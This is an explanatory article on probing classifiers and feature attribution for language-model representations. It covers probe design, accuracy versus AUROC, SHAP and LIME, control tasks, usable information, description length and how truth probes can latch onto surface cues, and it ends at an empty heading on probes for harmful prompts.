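# Probing classifiers on language model representations and SHAP feature attribution

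## Representations, probes and feature attributions

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information the activations carry. Common targets are the part of speech of a word, the tense of a sentence and the truth of a statement. Feature attribution gives each part of a model's input a score for its contribution to a single prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), one of the best-known attribution methods. A probe is itself a function with inputs and an output, so SHAP can also explain a probe's predictions.

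*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict facts about grammar and meaning. The name came a year later from Alain and Bengio (2016), who fitted linear classifiers to successive layers of image recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. In ResNet-50, a standard network for labelling photographs, the probes' error fell at almost every step, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Language researchers were doing similar work at the time. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) predicted a sentence's length, words and word order from a network's single vector for that sentence, and *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*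 (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to ten linguistic tasks. Feature attribution developed separately. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near that input. Lundberg and Lee (2016) then argued in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* that several such methods share one additive form, and their SHAP paper the following year identified six, including LIME.

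### From text to vectors

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out, each layer of a standard transformer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward block transforms each position on its own. Both blocks add their output to the vector already there. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the update for the whole set of vectors x at layer l is:

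x(l+1) = x(l) + A + F, where A = attention(x(l)) and F = feedforward(x(l) + A)

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at a position into probabilities for the next token.

The vector for one token at one layer is that token's representation at that layer, also called its hidden state. In a model with 12 layers, a text of ten tokens yields 120 representations, each a vector of 768 numbers if that is the model's vector size, not counting the ten vectors from the lookup table. The word "bank" starts from the same table entry in a text about rivers and one about loans, but its representations diverge as the attention blocks add information from the surrounding words.

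In most current language models, tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the representation of the third token cannot depend on the seventh. Only the last token's representation can depend on the entire text, so researchers often use it to probe for a property of the whole text. The alternative is to average the representations at all positions.

Researchers probe a frozen model, meaning one whose weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, and they blocked the probes' training signal from flowing back into it. If training the probe could change the network's weights, a good score might reflect information added by that training rather than information already in the original model.

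### The probing procedure

The tense task of Conneau and colleagues shows the steps.

1. Collect texts and label them with the property of interest. Conneau and colleagues took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and used an automatic parser to mark the main verb of each as past or present. They had 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing, with the classes in equal numbers. No target verb form occurred in more than one of these sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising particular verbs.
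2. Run the frozen model on every text.
3. Store the activations at a chosen layer and token. The recurrent and convolutional networks in this study gave one vector per sentence, which left nothing to choose. With a present-day language model the researcher has to pick a position, and usually repeats the exercise at every layer to see where the property is easiest to predict.
4. Fit a classifier that takes the stored vectors as input and the labels as targets.
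5. Score the classifier on held-out texts, which played no part in the fitting.

The labels never reach the language model, and the text never reaches the probe except through the stored vector.

For a property with two values, the usual choice is the logistic probe:

p(y=1|h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the representation, y is the label (for example, 1 for past and 0 for present), w is a vector with one weight for each coordinate of h, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each coordinate of h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), maps w·h + b to a probability between 0 and 1. An input of 2 gives a probability of about 0.88, 0 gives 0.5, and −2 gives about 0.12.

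Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which adds up −log(p) over the texts, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. A text adds about 0.13 to the loss when p is 0.88 and about 2.1 when p is 0.12, so confident mistakes dominate the total. Alain and Bengio point out that the problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. For a property with more than two values, the formula becomes softmax(Wh + b), with one row of W and one entry of b for each value.

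Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of representations. The probe measures how far h lies along that direction and predicts "past" when the distance exceeds a threshold. A logistic probe can therefore succeed only where a flat boundary separates the two classes reasonably well. For their main results, Conneau and colleagues used a small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries. Researchers still disagree about how flexible a probe should be.

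Even a linear probe can overfit its training data. Some early layers of the image networks that Alain and Bengio studied have a few million activations, and a probe with that many weights per class may memorise its examples. They warn that its score is then meaningless. They reduced the input by keeping a random subset of the activations or by averaging over regions of the image. Language model representations are much smaller, but a vector of several thousand coordinates is still large relative to a dataset of a few hundred labelled statements.

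Belinkov adds that the score depends on the probe, the dataset used to train the probe, the original model, and the data used to train that model. A sentence such as "layer 8 encodes tense" omits most of these factors.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of held-out texts that the probe classifies correctly, normally with a cutoff at a probability of 0.5. A raw figure says little without a baseline. In the tense task, guessing gives 50%. A recurrent encoder that Conneau and colleagues had trained to translate English into German supported a probe accuracy of 90.5%, which looks impressive until one sees that the same architecture with random weights reached 89.2%. (The random network still received ready-made word vectors as input, and those already hold a good deal of information about tense.)

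Accuracy can also be misleading when the classes are unequal in size. If 50 out of 1,000 statements are lies, a probe that labels every statement "honest" is 95% accurate but detects none of the lies.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a fixed cutoff or on class sizes. The curve plots the share of positive texts that the probe flags against the share of negative texts that it flags, as the cutoff moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two positives have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three negatives have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, while accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 is only 3 out of 5. Random scores would give an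 AUROC of 0.5, and an AUROC of 1 means that every positive scores higher than every negative.

AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks texts, so it can equal 1 even when the probe gives every text, positive or negative, a probability above 0.5. Anyone who wants to act on the probe's output still has to find a cutoff that works on new data.

### Attribution

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate attribution with a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. In an invented numerical version, the model gives an average patient a 10% probability of flu and this patient 60%. An additive attribution might assign 35 percentage points to sneezing, 25 to headache and −10 to the absence of fatigue. These scores sum to 50 points, the difference between the two patients' probabilities.

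An attribution is a score for how much one feature contributed to one prediction, where a feature is an input to the function being explained. If the function is a language model that classifies tweets by sentiment, the features are usually tokens. If the function is a probe, the features can be the coordinates of the representation. Many authors on probing also use "feature" to mean the property that a probe predicts, or the activations themselves, which causes some confusion.

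Attributions are local, meaning that each one concerns a single input, and another patient's headache may count for more or less. Accuracy summarises a whole test set and doesn't show why the model made its predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. But the explanation for one post attributed the prediction to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the word was an excellent predictor in that dataset but would be useless almost anywhere else.

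### Interventions and sparse autoencoders

Training a probe does not change the language model's computation. In an intervention, the researcher changes the model's activations during a run and compares the output with that of an ordinary run. If F is an output of interest, such as the probability of a particular next token, the effect of the intervention is F with the change minus F without it.

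Ablation removes a component, typically by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many texts. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Tang and colleagues, who found neurons that were active mainly on Chinese text and set them to zero, after which the model answered in English. Steering replaces the representation h with h + αv, where v is a vector the researcher chooses and α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to average the representations over prompts that bring out some behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that bring out its opposite.

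Both operations work cleanly only if the component represents a single concept. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so zeroing one neuron affects more than the researcher intended. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and store them as overlapping directions.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a representation as a few active units out of many, in the hope that each unit will be easier to interpret than a neuron. It has an encoder, which turns h into a much longer vector a, and a decoder, which turns a back into an approximation ĥ of the original. Training minimises

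‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction. The other penalises the total activity of the units, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Zhang and colleagues report that a is typically 16 to 128 times as long as h, which means roughly 12,000 to 98,000 units for a representation of 768 numbers. Researchers can train a probe on the units instead of the raw coordinates, ablate a unit, or steer along the direction that the decoder assigns to it. The reconstruction is never perfect, so a result about the units describes an approximation of h. Zhang and colleagues caution that even small errors can build up and move the model away from its normal behaviour.

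### Three questions

Suppose a language model sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and someone wants to know what tense has to do with it.

A probe tests whether a property can be read from a representation. If the probe predicts past or present tense on held-out reviews better than a stated baseline, that kind of probe can decode tense at that layer. Adi and colleagues also inferred that if no classifier succeeds, the property is absent, or at least not there in a useful form.

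A model may carry information about tense simply because predicting text requires it, without using that information when it judges a film. Zhang and colleagues state that high probe accuracy does not imply use, and according to Belinkov, much of the early probing work assumed that it does. Evidence of use has to come from interventions that change or remove the tense information and test whether the model's judgments change as expected.

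Attribution is the tool for finding which features a given prediction depends on. For one unfavourable film review, it may give most of the credit to the word "dull" and almost none to the verbs. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two families of methods in the same way, with attribution scoring what the words or phrases of an input contribute and probing looking for properties in a frozen model's representations. An attribution to "dull" identifies an input that mattered but does not show what the layers in between computed from it. If the function being explained is the tense probe, the scores describe what the probe's output depends on, and the language model's prediction about the film is not part of the calculation.

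## What probe accuracy measures

A probe's accuracy reflects both what the representation contains and how much work the probe does to get it out, and the number alone does not separate the two. A definition of decodability therefore has to mention the probe. A property is decodable at a given layer and token position if some probe in a stated family, such as all logistic probes, predicts it on new texts better than a stated baseline. With V for the family, h for the representation, z for the property and b for the baseline accuracy:

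max over g in V of P(g(h) = z) > b

The probability P is over texts from the same source as the training texts. Researchers can't search every probe in a family, so they report the accuracy of the one that training found. Apart from sampling error in the test set, that accuracy is a lower bound on the highest accuracy in the family. A property that is decodable at a layer may not be decodable there with a different probe family, baseline or source of texts.

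Most people who train a probe want to conclude something stronger, namely that the model represents the property. The usual inference runs as follows.

1. A probe predicts the property accurately on held-out texts.
2. A guess that ignored the representation would do worse, so the representation carries information about the property. This follows, provided that the test set is large enough and separate from the training set.
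3. The language model put the information into that form, and the probe only read it off. **This is the step that fails.** The representation may hold little more than the identity of the words, and the probe may have learned for itself which words go with which labels.
4. Therefore the model represents the property.

Suppose a representation merely recorded which words a sentence contains. A probe with enough labelled examples could learn that "walked" and "sang" go with the past and "walks" and "sings" with the present, and it would score well. But the model would have done nothing about tense beyond copying its input. (A dataset in which some surface cue happens to track the label can produce a high score too, and whether the model uses what a probe can read is a separate matter that calls for removal experiments.)

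### The data processing argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this worry into a proof. They measure information by mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

T is the property (part of speech, in the main experiments) and R is the representation. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits it takes to tell someone the value of T if they know only how common each value is. H(T | R) is the average for someone who also has the representation. A property with two equally common values has an entropy of 1 bit, so a mutual information of 1 bit would mean the representation determines the property's value.

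By the data processing inequality, processing a variable R cannot add information about another variable T: for any function c, I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R). A language model is a function M that maps a text S to representations, so two inequalities follow.

- M processes S, so I(T; M(S)) ≤ I(T; S).
- If M never maps two texts to the same representations, one can in principle recover S from M(S). Recovering it is also processing, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; M(S)).

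Both can hold only if the two quantities are equal. The representations therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption of unique representations a mild one, because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors for them to land on. (They ignore the limited precision of numbers in a computer.)

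This proof does not depend on training, so it also holds for a network with random weights, as long as the network gives different sentences different representations. An unlimited probe would give the same result for all such networks, and that result would be a fact about English, namely how far a sentence determines the parts of speech of its words. In a model whose tokens cannot attend to later ones, the same reasoning applies to the text up to and including the token being probed.

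The practical advice that Pimentel and colleagues draw from this is to use the strongest probe available. The average cross-entropy of any real probe is at least as large as H(T | R), which gives

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

and a better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true value. If mutual information is the target, they argue, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the structure.

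Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from this ideal. They probed multilingual BERT, a 2018 transformer in which tokens attend in both directions, on eleven languages and compared it with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. In English, part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe left 0.39, so sentence context contributed 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. In six of the eleven languages the estimated contribution was negative, including −0.13 bits in Turkish. The true value cannot be negative, because a representation in context already determines which word it belongs to. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of learning some functions from a finite training set. I(T; R) does not depend on that difficulty. Their probes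 partly measured how easily a certain kind of network can extract the information given a certain amount of training data, and they end by urging the field to define "ease of extraction" properly.

### Usable information

A definition already existed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, yet they are useless to an analyst who can't break the code. The remedy is to replace the ideal observer with a family V of predictors:

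H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f(y | x) that any f in V can achieve

H_V(Y) = the lowest average that V can achieve without seeing X

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

I_V equals mutual information if V contains every possible function, and it is zero if X and Y are independent. It is never negative if the predictors can ignore their input, as a logistic probe can by setting its weights to zero. Processing can also increase I_V. For example, decrypting a message raises the usable information for anyone who can read plain text. Similarly, a later layer can hold more usable information about tense than the earlier layer it was computed from, as *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) also points out.

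An ordinary probe is enough to estimate how much information about a label a given class of probes can use. The estimate is the entropy of the labels minus the probe's average cross-entropy on held-out texts. If past and present tense are equally common, the label entropy is 1 bit, so a logistic probe with an average held-out loss of 0.25 bits gives an estimate of 0.75 bits of tense information usable by logistic probes. The estimate has a definite meaning only if the class of probes is specified.

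The exclusive-or function (XOR) shows the dependence on the family clearly. Suppose an invented representation has two coordinates, a and b, each either 0 or 1. The coordinate a is 1 if a statement contains a negation, and b is 1 if the claim without the negation is true. The statement is then true exactly when one coordinate is 1 and the other is 0.

| Statement | a | b | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
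| Paris is in Spain | 0 | 0 | no |
| Paris is in France | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | no |

If the four kinds of statement are equally common, a and b together carry the full 1 bit about truth. For a logistic probe with all weights at zero, the corrections that the four statements call for cancel exactly, and because the loss is convex, no other setting does better. The fitted probe gives every statement a probability of 0.5, so its accuracy is 50% and the usable information for logistic probes is zero. (Some straight line does get three of the four right, but fitting by cross-entropy on equal numbers of each doesn't choose it.)

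A network with two hidden units, u = max(0, a + b) and v = max(0, a + b − 1), reaches 100% accuracy because u − 2v is 1 for the true statements and 0 for the false ones.

Now suppose the model's next layer computes u − 2v and stores the result as a third coordinate. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but a logistic probe there scores 100% because the model has now combined the negation with the claim. The small network scores 100% at both layers, so anyone who used only that probe would wrongly conclude that the earlier layer had computed whether the statement was true, when the probe had computed it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation encoding a property in a highly nonlinear way can have high mutual information with it but low usable information.

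### Control tasks

Usable information depends on the probe family but does not reveal how much of a probe's success comes from memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for that. They worked with ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, and with newspaper sentences in which every word carries one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Their control task works like this:

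1. List every word type, meaning every distinct word in the corpus.
2. For each word type, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags coming up more often, as they do in the real data.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same representations with these labels, and test it on held-out sentences.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar. To get them right, a probe has to recognise the word from its representation and remember the tag that goes with it, and for words it never met in training it can only guess. Hewitt and Liang then define

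selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In an invented example with two tags, noun and verb, the control task assigns each word one tag by coin toss and keeps it in every context. If "walk" is assigned noun, it counts as a noun even in "they walk home". The test set has 100 words, 90 of which also occur in the training set. A probe that memorised every training word's tag would get those 90 right and about half of the other ten, scoring about 95% on the control task. Suppose a large probe scores 96% on the real task and 94% on the control task, a selectivity of 2 points, while a linear probe scores 94% and 62%, a selectivity of 32. The large probe can memorise tags for nearly the whole vocabulary, so its 2-point lead over the linear probe on the real task is weak evidence about the representation.

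The actual results for ELMo's first layer were nearly as stark. The table also covers a harder task, finding the word that a given word depends on grammatically. The control for this task randomly assigns each word type to attach to itself, the first word in the sentence or the last. The bilinear probe is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words.

| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
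|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency, network with 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the larger network scored only a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe and could memorise far more. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units barely lowered accuracy on the real task and cut the control score by 12 points. The most popular safeguard at the time was dropout, which switches off units at random during training, but it barely helped. On dependencies, the network had a real advantage of 3.3 points, but it did even better on random attachments.

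Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to question the claim that ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better than its second. Earlier studies had based that claim on gaps in probe accuracy like the one Hewitt and Liang found, where a linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes use it.

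The suggestion is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the probe can learn a control task. With the same linear probe, control accuracy works out at 75.7% on an untrained network, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation too, and selectivity reflects both the probe's capacity to memorise and how easily it can read word identity from the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered the same problem with a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, contrary to the paper's other evidence. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that a random task measures only the probe.

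Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks for different reasons. They argue that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so there is no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it, and that giving every word one fixed tag removes the ambiguity that makes tagging hard. They propose keeping the real labels, degrading the representation (for instance, by replacing it with the word's fastText vector), and measuring how much information is lost. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent, in theory and in experiments, provided the control is randomised, so the choice between them matters less in practice than it might seem from these objections.

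A more serious limit is that control tasks suit properties of words. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. A probe can memorise a random label for "walk" and apply it whenever the word recurs. But most statements in a dataset about truth occur only once, and memorising a random label for one statement doesn't help the probe predict the label of another.

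### Untrained models and the number of examples

Researchers can also probe a model that has the same design but random weights, as Conneau and colleagues did for tense. Zhang and Bowman did this with recurrent networks in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018). Their probe had 1,000 hidden units and predicted parts of speech and "supertags", 1,327 finer categories that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The scores below are for the best layer above the word vectors.

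| Task and share of labels used | Best trained model (%) | Untrained model (%) | Most frequent tag for each word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, all labels | 97.0 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech, 1% of labels | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| Supertags, all labels | 93.1 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| Supertags, 1% of labels | 83.9 | 62.0 | 62.3 |

A probe's 97% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging is much less impressive given that assigning each word its most frequent tag scores 89.9% and a probe on an untrained network scores 93.8%. When the probes were trained on only 1% of the labels, however, the gap between trained and untrained networks grew from about 3 points to 20 on part-of-speech tagging, and from 8 to 22 on supertagging.

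Zhang and Bowman suspected that an untrained network mixes each word with its neighbours but leaves them recoverable, so a probe with plenty of labels can memorise combinations of words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words, and the untrained networks beat every trained one. The trained networks' advantage on tags therefore cannot come from easier access to the neighbouring words. This result is better evidence of learned grammar than the tagging scores are.

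A probe trained on too few labelled examples may overfit or miss a regularity that is present, while one trained on very many can memorise enough of them to reach a score that reflects little about the model. Measuring accuracy at several training sizes is therefore more informative than measuring it at one.

The size of the test set also matters. An accuracy of 80% on 200 held-out statements has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, which is larger than many of the differences between layers that researchers report. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found that common probing datasets ranged from a few hundred examples to more than 100,000, and they propose a way to choose the training set size for comparing two probes or two models. A researcher first runs a small pilot and notes the difference between the two scores, then chooses a training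 set large enough that each score is unlikely to differ from the best achievable one by more than half that difference. In their bound, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a difference half as large takes four times as many. If the pilot difference is very small, say half a point, the two may be equal, in which case more data will not separate them.

### Description length

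*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it into one number. In its setup, Alice has all the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, sending a label to which the probe gives probability p would take −log₂(p) bits, so the total would be the probe's cross-entropy. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it to him.

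Their "online code" handles this without sending the probe at all. Alice sends a first small block of labels with no compression, at log₂(K) bits each for K possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on that block, from the same starting point, and Alice uses it to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on. Voita and Titov placed the cuts at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on up to the whole. The description length is

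t₁ · log₂(K) + the sum over later blocks of −log₂ p(labels in the block | their representations)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and p comes from the probe trained on all earlier blocks.

In an invented example, Alice sends 1,000 binary labels in blocks of 100, 100 and 800. For one property, a probe trained on the first 100 labels gives every later label a probability of 0.9, which takes 0.152 bits per label. The total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. For another property, the probe is still at chance after 100 labels and reaches 0.9 only after 200, so the total is 100 + 100 + 800 × 0.152, or about 322 bits. A probe trained on all the data would score the same for both properties, but the code is 85 bits longer for the one that takes more examples to learn.

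Their other method, the variational code, measures the probe's complexity directly by adding the number of bits needed to describe its weights to the cross-entropy. It prunes units that take more bits to describe than they save in cross-entropy.

On ELMo, the two codes gave results consistent with each other but not with accuracy. Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's tasks and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On the word vectors, the layer before any context is added, the probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random ones. By accuracy, the word vectors encode random tags better than real ones. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. At the first contextual layer, it took 96 and 515 kilobits. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the word vectors, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order for eight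 designs and description length for none. Changing the random seed could also reverse the accuracy ranking of ELMo's two contextual layers, which scored 97.48% and 97.31% with one seed and 97.38% and 97.48% with another.

Description length also shows a wider gap than accuracy does between trained and untrained models, without limiting the number of training labels. In another experiment, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for trained ELMo and 95.7% for a version with random weights above the word vectors, but the random version's online code was about 50% longer, at 294 kilobits compared with 192.

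Description length is a better summary than accuracy for most purposes, but like any other score on a fixed dataset, it can't show whether a probe relies on a surface cue. If a surface cue predicts the label, a probe will learn it quickly and the description length will be small. Like accuracy, description length also depends on the probe and the data.

### Controls on current models

These experiments used ELMo, multilingual BERT and recurrent networks from 2018. Those models are small by today's standards, and a 2026 model would probably not give the same percentages. The confounds remain, because current models also carry the identity of their input words from layer to layer.

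Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, built the control into their data. They wrote four-word sequences that follow abstract patterns such as ABBA, using two vocabularies with no words in common. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" are both ABBA. They trained a linear probe to identify the pattern from sequences in one vocabulary and tested it only on sequences in the other, so memorising facts about "cat" and "dog" would not help. They also trained an identical probe to predict the visible token instead of the pattern. This directly measures how readable word identity is at each layer, which Hewitt and Liang had to infer from selectivity.

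In Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, the pattern probe transferred best in the middle layers, while the token probe did worse over the same range. Zhang, Shen and colleagues conclude that the middle layers turn information about tokens into information about relations. The transfer result is good evidence that the pattern probe does not depend on particular words. The token result is harder to interpret because both probes take as input the update that a layer adds, x(l+1) − x(l), not the whole representation. A drop in token accuracy therefore shows that the middle layers add little information about the visible token, but the representation may still carry the token's identity from earlier layers.

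### Simple or complex probes

The argument for simple probes is that they are less able to learn the task themselves. The linear probes in Hewitt and Liang's experiments were also the most selective, without any tuning. But a linear probe will miss a property that is encoded nonlinearly, as in the XOR example. The larger network's 3.3-point gain on dependencies suggests that ELMo encoded some information about sentence structure in a form that the bilinear probe could not extract.

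Hewitt and Liang found that their network probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the annotators had tagged it as singular. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network detected separately that the word was plural and that it was part of a name, then combined the two itself. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the network was more accurate overall, so someone relying on the linear probe would misjudge the representation more often. This reply is fair if the aim is to estimate how much information the representation contains, but it does not address the concern that the probe did the combining, as the small network did with a and b in the XOR case.

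Linear probes can miss information that the rest of a language model can use, because the model's later layers are not linear. This weakens an argument researchers often make for linear probes, that linearly readable information is what the rest of the model can exploit. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* defines information as usable when the later layers could extract it, which allows nonlinear steps. By that definition, the XOR representation holds perfectly usable information about truth.

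Researchers can resolve much of the dispute by specifying what they want to show. To argue that a model has already computed a property, a researcher needs the weakest probe that succeeds, since a weak probe cannot have done much of the computing itself. A claim that the property is not readable requires showing that even the strongest probe fails. Reporting results from several probes serves both purposes. Belinkov describes a similar, later proposal by Pimentel and co-workers that studies show how accuracy trades off against complexity across a range of probes.

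### When a probe fails

Like Adi and colleagues, Hupkes and colleagues took a probe's failure as evidence that the information was absent. Belinkov quotes them as writing in 2018 that low accuracy "suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". The data processing argument makes that conclusion hard to defend. If the text determines the tense of a sentence, and the model gives different texts different representations, then the representation contains the information about tense, however badly the probe does. A failed probe shows only that a particular family of probes, trained on a particular number of labelled examples, could not predict the property from the representation at one layer and one position.

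In a model whose tokens cannot attend to later ones, a token's representation contains no information about later text beyond what can be predicted from the text so far. A probe on that token can therefore fail to detect a property that depends on later text, even if the model represents the property at a later token.

Like a low score, a tie with a baseline doesn't show that a layer has learned nothing about a property. Hewitt and Liang's network probe tagged parts of speech with 97.0% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 97.1% on the untrained network. But selectivity was 8.8 on the trained layer and 1.6 on the untrained network. The probe had far more trouble recognising individual words in the trained layer but tagged them about as well, so it must have been relying on something else that training had put there.

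Some null results are stronger evidence than others. If a neural network probe predicts tense well at layer 4 but fails at layer 30 with the same texts and labels, the labels are sound, the training procedure works, and the difference lies in the representations. If accuracy at layer 30 also stays flat as the training set grows, a shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation. It is then reasonable to conclude that probes of that kind cannot recover tense from layer 30. The model may still be able to use tense, because the layers above layer 30 form a much larger network than the probe and may be able to extract information that the probe cannot.

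## When a probe learns a surface cue instead of the property

Even a probe that has not memorised its training data can detect something other than the intended property. Suppose a researcher collects true and false statements, and most of the true ones end with a full stop while most of the false ones do not. A probe can then reach high accuracy by detecting the full stop. It does equally well on held-out statements from the same collection, because they have the same pattern. The full stop is a surface cue, meaning a feature that correlates with the label in one dataset but is not the property the researcher wanted to measure.

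Control tasks do not detect this confound. A low score on random labels suggests that the probe memorised little, but randomising the labels also breaks their link to the cue. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a description expressed with 63.6% accuracy on held-out texts. Shuffling the training labels reduced accuracy to 10.6%, close to the 10% expected by chance. But a classifier that saw only the words of the descriptions reached 54.6%. Word choice alone could therefore account for about five-sixths of the probe's margin over chance.

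### A cue that matches 90% of the labels

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, and 90% of the true statements end with a full stop but only 10% of the false ones do. A probe that detects only the full stop is then 90% accurate. On any other dataset, its accuracy is the share of statements that are either true with a full stop or false without one.

| Collection | Full stop matches the label | Probe that reads the full stop | Probe that reads truth |
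|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Full stops unrelated to truth | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Correlation reversed | 10% | 10% | 100% |

AUROC follows the same pattern in this example, with values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A probe that had learned nothing would score about 50%, so a score of 10% means the probe has learned something that now usually predicts the wrong label.

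Real probes usually combine several signals. Suppose the representation also has a coordinate that tracks truth and agrees with the label 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to full stops. A logistic probe with plenty of training data uses both signals. The full stop moves the input of the sigmoid up or down by ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, and the truth coordinate moves it by ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.4. When the two disagree, the larger shift from the full stop determines the prediction, so the probe makes the same predictions as before and still scores 90%, 50% and 10%.

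A cue can be less trivial than punctuation. In the earlier example of statements about Paris, one coordinate recorded whether the claim would be true without its negation. A probe trained only on statements without negations could learn that coordinate and score 100%, then get every negated statement wrong, because negation reverses a claim's truth. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann showed that early truth probes did not generalize to negated statements, and Marks and Tegmark suggested that such probes may have found something that only correlates with truth in their training data.

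### Probes for harmful prompts

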